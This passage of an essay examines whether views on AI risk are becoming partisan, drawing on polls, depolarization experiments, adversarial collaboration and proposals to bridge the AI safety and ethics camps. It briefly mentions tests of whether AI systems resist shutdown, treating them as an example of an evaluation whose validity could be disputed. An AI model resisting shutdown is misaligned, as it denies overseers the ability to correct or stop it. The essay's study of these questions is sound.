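Alliances across parties are common. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, have both called for federal action. In 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing advanced AI. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. Democrats are also divided among themselves. Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed the state's bill on catastrophic risk. Claims Journal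 reports that many candidates from both parties ran against the expansion of AI in the 2026 campaign.

Money from AI interests has also gone to both parties. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It supports candidates in either party who want light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates in either party who want safeguards. Two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democrat, lead the group. Spending like this sets politicians against members of their own party. Voters may not learn much about AI from it, though, because the funds' advertisements don't have to mention AI.

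### Would a party label change people's minds?

None of the figures above comes from an experiment, so they can't show how many Republicans would stop supporting regulation if Trump attacked it by name. Researchers could test this by repeating Barber and Pope's experiment on Trump's endorsements with an AI law. Trump has come close to taking both sides on AI, first resisting a slowdown and then announcing safety assessments.

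In Little and Nunnari's experiment with ballot proposals, party endorsements shifted support by about 12 points. If Democrats adopted AI regulation as their cause and Republican support fell by the full 12 points, from 61% to 49%, the gap between the parties would grow from 19 points to 31, even if Democratic support stayed the same. This is a rough guess, because most people had probably never heard of the ballot proposals.

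In Macy and colleagues' experiment, chance largely decided which party took which side in each separate group of participants. By the same logic, Republicans could have become the party of AI restraint, with Bannon and Hawley as its best-known voices, if Trump had been the first to speak against the technology companies.

Voters' low interest in AI should make them easier to influence. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who seriously expected to die would presumably rank it higher, so many of the answers about extinction may be expressive or barely considered. In the CNN poll in September, by contrast, nearly two-thirds of voters said AI and data centres would be extremely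 or very important to their vote. But calling an issue important is easier than ranking it above prices or health care, and data centres also affect people's electricity bills.

### Britain and the European Union

Government support for AI safety in Britain has survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and founded the government's AI Safety Institute. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute, but in 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, not bias or freedom of speech. That change matters to the dispute between the safety and ethics camps, which doesn't correspond to the divide between left and right in this case.

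The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, so members of the main groups on the left, in the centre and on the right voted for it. Regulating AI therefore doesn't have to divide parties. Voters may be more or less divided than the politicians who represent them, though. European parties also have to form coalitions, while American leaders gain more from a clear contrast with the other party.

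### Will AI follow climate change?

One reason to expect views on AI risk to divide by party, as views on climate change did, is that both problems seem to call for regulation of powerful industries, which Democrats generally like better than Republicans do. In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. Each side could base its view of AI on the concerns it already has, and an argument about data centres and electricity could then turn into the old argument about energy.

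Merkley and Stecula found a Republican backlash against Democratic leaders. This suggests that Democrats would threaten bipartisan agreement more by making AI safety their own issue than Trump does by being enthusiastic about AI. Democrats have a reason to do so, because the issue is popular and most of their voters dislike Trump's record on it.

The argument against a repeat of the earlier partisan split is that concern about AI crosses party lines. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he feared for his job and had *Terminator* in mind, and neither worry is partisan. Prominent people on the right object to AI on religious and populist grounds unrelated to environmentalism. A Republican can agree with Hawley's warnings about AI without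 feeling that she has joined the other side.

This second prediction fits the current polls better. Most Republicans want stricter regulation, neither party has won voters' trust on AI, and politicians within each party disagree. But coalitions like these are easier to maintain while nobody has to vote on a major bill, and by October Congress hadn't passed one to regulate AI. A law would force the many uncommitted Republicans to choose between their voters and their president. The most likely result may be that the parties divide over data centres and particular laws but still agree that AI is dangerous.

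Polls in 2027 can test the two predictions if pollsters repeat the questions of 2026 word for word.

| Result in 2026 | If AI follows climate change | If the coalitions hold |
|---|---|---|
| 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too quickly | The share falls while the Democratic share holds or rises | Both parties' shares rise and fall together |
| 61% of Republicans want stricter regulation | Fewer than half do, especially after Democrats campaign on it | A majority still do |
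| 42% of Republicans are unsure about Trump's handling of AI | Most of them come to approve | They divide between approval and disapproval |
| 39% of adults trust neither party on AI | The share shrinks as people choose their own party | The share stays above a third |
| The parties are 1 point apart on whether AI is at least somewhat risky | A clear gap opens | The gap stays close to zero |

The last row would be the most informative. Republicans who turn against an AI law because Democrats wrote it may still consider AI as risky as they did before. If they also start saying that AI isn't risky, when nothing has happened to make it safer, party loyalty will have influenced their views on the facts, as it did with climate change.

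## What has reduced sorting elsewhere, and what has been tried in AI?

Researchers have tested dozens of ways to improve relations between Democrats and Republicans. Most aim to reduce dislike, which is worthwhile in itself, but people can like their opponents and still hold all of their own side's opinions. Judging what works therefore requires separating three outcomes: less dislike, less distance between opinions, and less alignment of opinions with group.

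Suppose two groups of 50 people rate a policy from 1 to 7. Everyone in group A answers 6, everyone in group B answers 2, and each group rates the other at 20 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Three things could improve.

| | Rating of the other group | Distance between the two opinions | Correlation between group and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Both groups warm to each other | 40 | 4 | 1 |
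| Group A moves to 5 and group B to 3 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 people in each group adopt the other group's opinion | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |

Only the last change reduces sorting. The two opinions are as far apart as before, but it is now hard to predict from a person's group which opinion she holds. Real groups contain a range of opinions, so the second and third outcomes usually change together.

### Short treatments for dislike

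The largest comparison of treatments is by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They asked academics and campaigners for ideas, received 252 from 419 people in 17 countries, and tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 American partisans. Most treatments were a short video, article or exercise. They measured dislike on a scale from 0 to 100, combining the feeling thermometer with a test in which participants divided 50 cents with a stranger from the other party.

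| Treatment | Change in dislike |
|---|---|
| Video of people with opposed politics getting on well | −10.5 |
| Article about an "exhausted majority" in both parties that is tired of conflict | −10.2 |
| Article about a national identity that both parties share | −9.2 |
| Videos of sympathetic people with unexpected views | −9.0 |
| Figures on how far the parties agree about eight policies | −3.4 |
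| Stories of suffering that led people to the other party's views | −2.1 |
| Article claiming that one's own party will dominate for years | No reduction |

Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced dislike. On the thermometer alone, the average improvement was 5 points, enough to offset about eight years of growth in American partisan dislike. People also gave the stranger an average of 2.2 cents more, from a baseline of 17.6 cents. Treatments that featured likeable people or shared identities worked best, and evidence of agreement on policy worked less well. A video that presented the super-rich as a common enemy was among the three weakest treatments, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to unite the AI safety and AI ethics camps against the AI companies.

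Two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues followed up on ten of the successful treatments, including the seven strongest. Six still had a detectable effect, but on average only 32% of the original improvement remained. The team had not expected the effects of a single online exposure to last, and mainly wanted to find out which strategies work at all.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) found much the same in a review of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. Three-quarters of the improvement was gone after one week, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025).

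Holliday and colleagues tested whether more treatment would make the improvement larger or longer-lasting. They gave some of 3,500 people several treatments in one sitting, and gave some of another 5,000 or so a repeat treatment later. Neither approach helped much. They conclude that lasting change probably requires politicians to behave differently and incentives in politics and the media to change. That may be right, but their experiments show only that the effects of short treatments fade, and don't show that these broader changes would have lasting effects.

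### Conversations with the other side

In one experiment, knowingly talking to a political opponent made people warmer towards the other party's voters, but the effect had disappeared three months later. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes. All 478 people in the first experiment described their perfect day to a supporter of the other party, but the researchers told only some of them which party their partner supported. Those who knew ended up 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters than those who didn't.

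A second experiment, with 338 people, added political conversations in which pairs discussed either what they liked about their own parties or what they disliked about each other's. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer, but neither political topic had a clear effect, and people who had discussed their own party's strengths felt less listened to. Neither experiment found a reliable change in policy views. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports a similar pattern in Britain, where a discussion raised sympathy for the other side's supporters by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, but by less when the two people disagreed.

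Most public meetings between AI camps resemble the political conversations. Organizers invite a safety researcher and an ethics researcher to a panel because they disagree, then ask them to explain why. Dinner afterwards may improve their relationship more than the panel does, though probably not for long. Neither is likely to change their views on open-weight models.

### Does less dislike change opinions?

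If people take positions out of dislike for an opposing group, they should become less partisan when the dislike fades. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested this in five experiments with 12,341 people.

Four of the experiments used a trust game. A player supposedly from the other party decided how much money to send to the participant, the researchers tripled the amount, and the participant chose how much to send back. Over three rounds, some participants played with generous players and others with players who sent nothing. Playing with generous players made people warmer towards the other party, by about as much as Americans had cooled towards the opposing party over three decades.

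Broockman and colleagues then asked participants to estimate the unemployment rate and the number of deaths from COVID-19, after reminding them that Trump had been president for four years. They also showed some participants how their member of Congress had voted, to see whether they would adopt the same positions. Warmer feelings did not affect the estimates, how far people followed their representatives, or support for democratic norms, although people became more comfortable with the idea of meeting supporters of the other party.

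This is fairly strong evidence that present dislike doesn't keep most partisan opinions in place. But loyalty to their own party could still have kept people's opinions where they were, since the game changed only their feelings towards the other party. Dislike could also have shaped opinions years ago that a few minutes of generosity can't undo. Someone who turned against nuclear power because she disliked its supporters is unlikely to reconsider it because one of them sent her some money in a game.

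Voelkel and colleagues found a somewhat closer connection between dislike and bias about politicized facts, such as whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump had lawfully won an election. Treatments that reduced dislike more also tended to reduce this bias more (a correlation of 0.45 across treatments), and five of the 25 treatments reduced the bias significantly. But reductions in dislike were only weakly related to reductions in support for undemocratic practices (0.25), and not at all to reductions in support for violence (−0.02). Academics had predicted a correlation of 0.46 for both. The article about the exhausted majority, one of the treatments that reduced dislike most, increased support for undemocratic practices.

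American results may not hold elsewhere. In an experiment in nine democracies, described in the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, some people read that political opponents often have a lot in common and then listed three similarities. This improved feelings toward opponents by 3 to 10 points and made people less willing to discriminate against them and more willing to compromise, but it had no effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that dislike there may be too strong for an experiment to reduce, which is hard to reconcile with the 23 treatments that did reduce it. Thinking about similarities could also make people more tolerant without changing how much they dislike opponents. Becoming more tolerant of opponents is also different from changing one's mind about a policy or a fact.

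### Changing what people see online

People often advise partisans to follow a few accounts from the other side. Christopher Bail and colleagues tested this advice in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). They paid regular Twitter users, both Democrats and Republicans, to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organizations on the opposing side.

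Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative, by between 0.11 and 0.59 standard deviations depending on how closely they followed it. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough that it could have been chance. Following the opposing side's bot therefore strengthened the link between party and opinion, at least among Republicans.

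The messages the bot shared may explain the failure. It mostly passed on what prominent opponents say to their own supporters, so readers saw many cues from the opposing group and few arguments meant for them. Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, showed people arguments and evidence, which moved partisans in the intended direction even when their own leader disagreed. An AI safety researcher who wants to understand accelerationists would probably learn more from their best essay than from their loudest accounts.

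Exposure to the other side doesn't always backfire. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that such news did not make people more negative towards the opposing party or ideology, but did make them colder towards people who disagreed with them on particular issues, such as immigration.

Another approach is to change the order in which people see posts without changing their sources. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and up others'. People who saw fewer of them became about 2 degrees warmer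 towards the other party, while those who saw more became colder by about the same amount.

That is less than half the effect of an average short treatment. But a feed can stay reordered for years, while a video ends after a few minutes, so the smaller effect might be more useful if it lasted. Ten days is too short to tell whether it would. The experiment again measured dislike, and nobody yet knows whether a calmer feed would make AI researchers' technical opinions less dependent on their camp.

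### A weekend of deliberation

The clearest changes in voters' opinions come from a much more expensive method, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A representative sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small moderated groups, questions experts and politicians, and then answers the questionnaire again.

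In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans and Democrats also rated each other more than 10 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer. A comparison group that stayed at home did not change in the same way (Fishkin et al., *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021).

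On these questions, many people gave up a position typical of their party, so sorting fell as well as dislike. The participants also talked about politics, the subject that had made Santoro and Broockman's video calls less warm. One likely reason for the difference is that these participants discussed particular proposals. Santoro and Broockman deliberately had people discuss the parties themselves, because Democrats and Republicans who discuss a single issue often find they agree.

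Nobody can say which part of the weekend mattered most, because every participant received the briefing material, the moderators, the experts and each other's company. People who give up a long weekend to discuss policy may also be more open-minded than most. A follow-up about a year later found lasting differences in political engagement and voting, but that doesn't show that opinions on the five issues stayed where they were after the weekend.

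AI researchers already have information and access to experts, so they might gain less from such a weekend. They could still discuss specific proposals with a moderator and record their opinions before and after. If a conference on AI governance did this, its organizers would at least learn whether any participants had changed their minds.

### Surprising validators

A surprising validator is someone who endorses a claim usually associated with their opponents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea, and Bayes' rule explains why it could work. An endorsement is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false.

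A voter might give a claim about climate change a 30% chance of being true. She thinks a Democratic politician would probably endorse it whether or not it was true. She thinks a Republican seldom would, but would be five times as likely to endorse it if it were true as if it were false.

| What she learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Her new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
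| A particular Democrat endorses it | 95% | 76% | 35% |
| A particular Republican endorses it | 20% | 4% | 68% |
| At least one of 50 Republicans endorses it | Almost 100% | 87% | 33% |

The last row assumes that the 50 Republicans decide independently. A campaign that searched among them would probably find one who agreed with the claim even if it were false, so his endorsement should hardly move her. Similarly, each camp in the AI debate can find some distinguished person who has left the other side, so the share of a camp's members who have changed their minds is more informative than the most famous name among them.

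Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested surprising validators in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018). In a survey experiment, they showed participants a correction of false claims about climate science and attributed it to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan scientists. Corrections from Republicans were the most effective at persuading people that climate scientists agree about warming, though the effect varied with the reader's own party. By contrast, Merkley and Stecula found a backlash when Democrats spoke up for climate science.

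The correction suggests to a Republican reader both that the case must be strong, if even a Republican accepts it, and that a good Republican may believe it. Improved accuracy doesn't show which of these mattered, and people who changed their answers for the second reason were still following their group. A single survey experiment also can't show that the effect lasts.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated party from opinion more cleanly. In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans chose a political issue, wrote their view and discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and whether it agreed with the participant. They compared the two surprising combinations, a chatbot from the participant's party that disagreed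 and one from the other party that agreed, with a chatbot from the participant's party that agreed.

| Change | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in warmth towards the two parties | −3.1 | −5.3 |
| How much further the other party's view seems than one's own party's | −4.6 | −9.6 |
| Extremity of the participant's own view | No clear change | No clear change |

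The agreeable opponent narrowed the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties mostly by warming feelings towards the other party, while the disagreeable ally did so mostly by cooling feelings towards their own. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so people may not seek them out.

At least four weeks later, only one effect remained. People who had talked to a dissenting member of their own party still saw their party's position as further from their own than the comparison group did. A single conversation apparently gave them a more lasting sense that their party was not unanimous.

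Neither surprising combination changed people's own positions, whereas Republican corrections made people more accurate about climate science. Perhaps a chatbot that plays a Republican has less authority than a real Republican. The participants had also chosen issues that mattered to them and had just written out their opinions. Opinions on policy may also be harder to change than beliefs about what scientists think.

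### How scientists settle disputes

Scientists have a method designed for disputes over evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which hardly anyone concedes a point, and proposed adversarial collaboration instead. He, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig set out a protocol in 2001, when Mellers acted as arbiter between the other two. Its main rules are:

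1. The two sides choose a neutral arbiter, who supervises the work and keeps the records.
2. They design a study together. Before it starts, each side says which results would change its mind at least a little, and how it would explain results it doesn't expect.
3. They accept that the first study may settle nothing, and each side can propose a further one.
4. They agree in advance to publish together, whatever the result, and to state what they still disagree about.

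Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, who have promoted the method at the University of Pennsylvania, also ask each side to describe the other's position in terms the other accepts. This prevents people from testing a claim that nobody makes.

The second rule deals most directly with motivated reasoning. If Lena had recorded how much she trusted the shutdown test before seeing the result, she could not have lowered her rating because she disliked the result. Ruth, the honest sceptic, could have said in advance that a finding of resistance would make her trust the test less.

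Kahneman later took part in a collaboration on money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off in reports that people made on their phones during the day. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the phone data, with Mellers again as facilitator, and published *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved* (2023).

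Happiness leveled off at an income of around $100,000 among the unhappiest 15–20% of people, but kept rising with income among the rest. The earlier study's questions had distinguished well between degrees of misery but poorly between degrees of happiness, because most people had given nearly the highest possible answers. Each side had found part of the pattern, and neither would likely have found the rest by defending its own paper.

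Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report a more recent success in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). Two groups of researchers disagreed about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. The question was whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. Language models organized the two sides' claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments, which the researchers then refined.

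In two preregistered experiments, the answer was yes, and the two groups' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues hoped that an AI system would also seem impartial to both sides. They did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the AI may have contributed little. An AI system would seem less obviously neutral in an argument about whether AI is dangerous.

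Both disputes were about questions that data could answer within a few months. No experiment can test whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, which helps explain why the 2023 collaboration on AI risk left its two groups more than a hundredfold apart. The method should work better on narrower questions, such as whether a particular test of resistance to shutdown measures what its designers say it does.

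### Proposals for the AI camps

Bristow and colleagues propose five ways to bring the safety and ethics camps closer together. They give examples of each, but no measurements of whether any has worked.

| Proposal | An example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Assign different concerns to different teams in one institution | A plan to use existing agencies to govern AI | No effect on the camps |
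| Work together across disciplines and backgrounds | Open letters on deepfakes and on protection for independent testers of AI | No effect on the camps |
| Test disputed claims | Studies of whether ethics and safety compete for attention | Answers to some of the claims |
| Be a surprising validator | An ethics researcher who says that not all AI hype is snake oil | Effects on voters, not on AI researchers |
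| Give the public a say in how AI develops | Alignment Assemblies, which collect public views on AI | No effect on the camps |

The third proposal has the best record so far. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for instance, make the simplest version of the distraction argument hard to defend. But an answer to a disputed question helps only if both sides accept the test. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether critics of the safety camp changed their minds. An adversarial collaboration between the camps on what funders and lawmakers neglect would be more persuasive, because the critics would have helped design it.

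For the fourth proposal, Bristow and colleagues also mention safety researchers who criticize colleagues for dismissing algorithmic harms or for talking about "p(doom)". They hope such people will prevent pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone is afraid to speak up because each person thinks nobody else in the group has doubts. This is plausible for AI, since the language researchers surveyed in 2022 greatly overestimated how many colleagues had complete faith in scaling. The one effect that lasted in Kim and colleagues' experiment also suggests that hearing an ally dissent can change how united a group seems.

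However, a safety researcher who defends the ethics camp may lose friends in her own camp, and she is useful as a validator only while people regard her as a member of it. If her colleagues treat every concession as a defection, they will soon have no validators left.

In November 2025, authors of the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower change, in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed, among other things, that:

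- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger form of general intelligence, which may not happen this decade.
- If someone did build and deploy such a system soon, it would not be a normal technology.
- Nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
- AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.
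- Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and governments should learn to track what the industry is doing.

Some of the most useful items in the statement are conditional. Both sides agree about what a very powerful system would mean, and disagree mainly about how soon one might exist. Much of their dispute is therefore about a forecast, which events will eventually settle, and not about values. The statement also gives readers some surprising validators, since people known for scepticism about rapid progress accept that the control problem is unsolved, and people known for predicting superintelligence accept that it may take longer.

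No published study has measured the statement's effect on readers, and no one has shown that writing it changed its authors' opinions. They may have already agreed on everything in it. The statement was also not an agreement between the safety and ethics camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither. A simple test would be to show AI researchers the same list with either one side's names or both sides' names on it, and ask how far they accept each item.

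### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the two camps can deal with their differences. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the differences. In "compartmentalized coexistence", the two sides share conferences and committees but talk past each other. In "critical bridging", people map what they disagree about and work together where they can.

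The third way is easy to mistake for success, because a conference can give fairness one session and control of advanced AI another, and everyone will be polite. But both fields may then neglect the problems they share, and each may reinvent the other's methods. Bristow and colleagues' first proposal, to give different concerns to different teams, carries the same risk. It may still be a good way to settle a dispute over priorities, because two teams with separate budgets don't have to agree about which problem is worse.

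Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging and think it should start with problems that both fields already study, such as unreliable benchmarks. They suggest joint attempts to find faults in AI systems, evaluations that both sides design, and workshops with structured disagreement. They leave aside the harder task of reconciling their philosophies, and hope that joint work will bring the two communities together over time.

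Research on voters gives this plan only modest support. The plan resembles America in One Room in that people would discuss a specific problem rather than each other's group, and joint work lasts much longer than a 12-minute call. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not test whether people who work together come to trust each other's evidence. They found overlap among existing papers, which suggests that there is something to work on together but doesn't show that the work would reduce sorting. A funder could test whether it does by choosing at random among suitable applications for joint projects, then comparing the opinions of successful and unsuccessful applicants a year later.

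These plans mostly leave out accelerationists. Bristow and colleagues recognize e/acc as a separate group, but their plan, like Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's, concentrates on bringing the safety and ethics camps together. Uniting those two might make the debate simpler but more hostile, if the current three camps, which sometimes agree in pairs, became two that never agree.

### Conflicts that are not misunderstandings

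Some critics reject bridging altogether, including the suggestion that both sides have something of value to say. Bristow and colleagues think these critics are a minority, but their objection is serious, because talk of common ground can hide a real conflict of interest. If a company used an illustrator's pictures without paying her, their dispute is about payment, not a misunderstanding. A committee that brings them together and publishes a statement in favour of "responsible AI" would improve the company's reputation without getting her paid.

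Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that confrontation may be more useful where compromise would lead to "ethics- or safety-washing", in which an organization adopts the language of ethics or safety without changing what it does. The experiments on voters also give the critics some support. Several of the treatments that best reduced dislike avoided the subject of disagreement, and warmer feelings did little to change people's opinions. A camp with less power could therefore become friendlier towards its opponents and get nothing in return.

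Defenders of bridging reply that they don't ask anyone to give up a real disagreement. Critical bridging includes recording the differences that nobody can reconcile, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a way to decide where joint work should stop and negotiation begin. As a condition for cooperation, some ethics researchers want the safety camp to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety researcher could accept that without lowering her estimate of the danger.

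The reply is convincing on questions of fact but less so on questions of money and power. Adversarial collaboration requires people to agree on a test but not to compromise, and conflicting interests are no reason to avoid finding out what is true. The illustrator and the company could jointly establish how many of her pictures were in the training data, then go to court over what she is owed.
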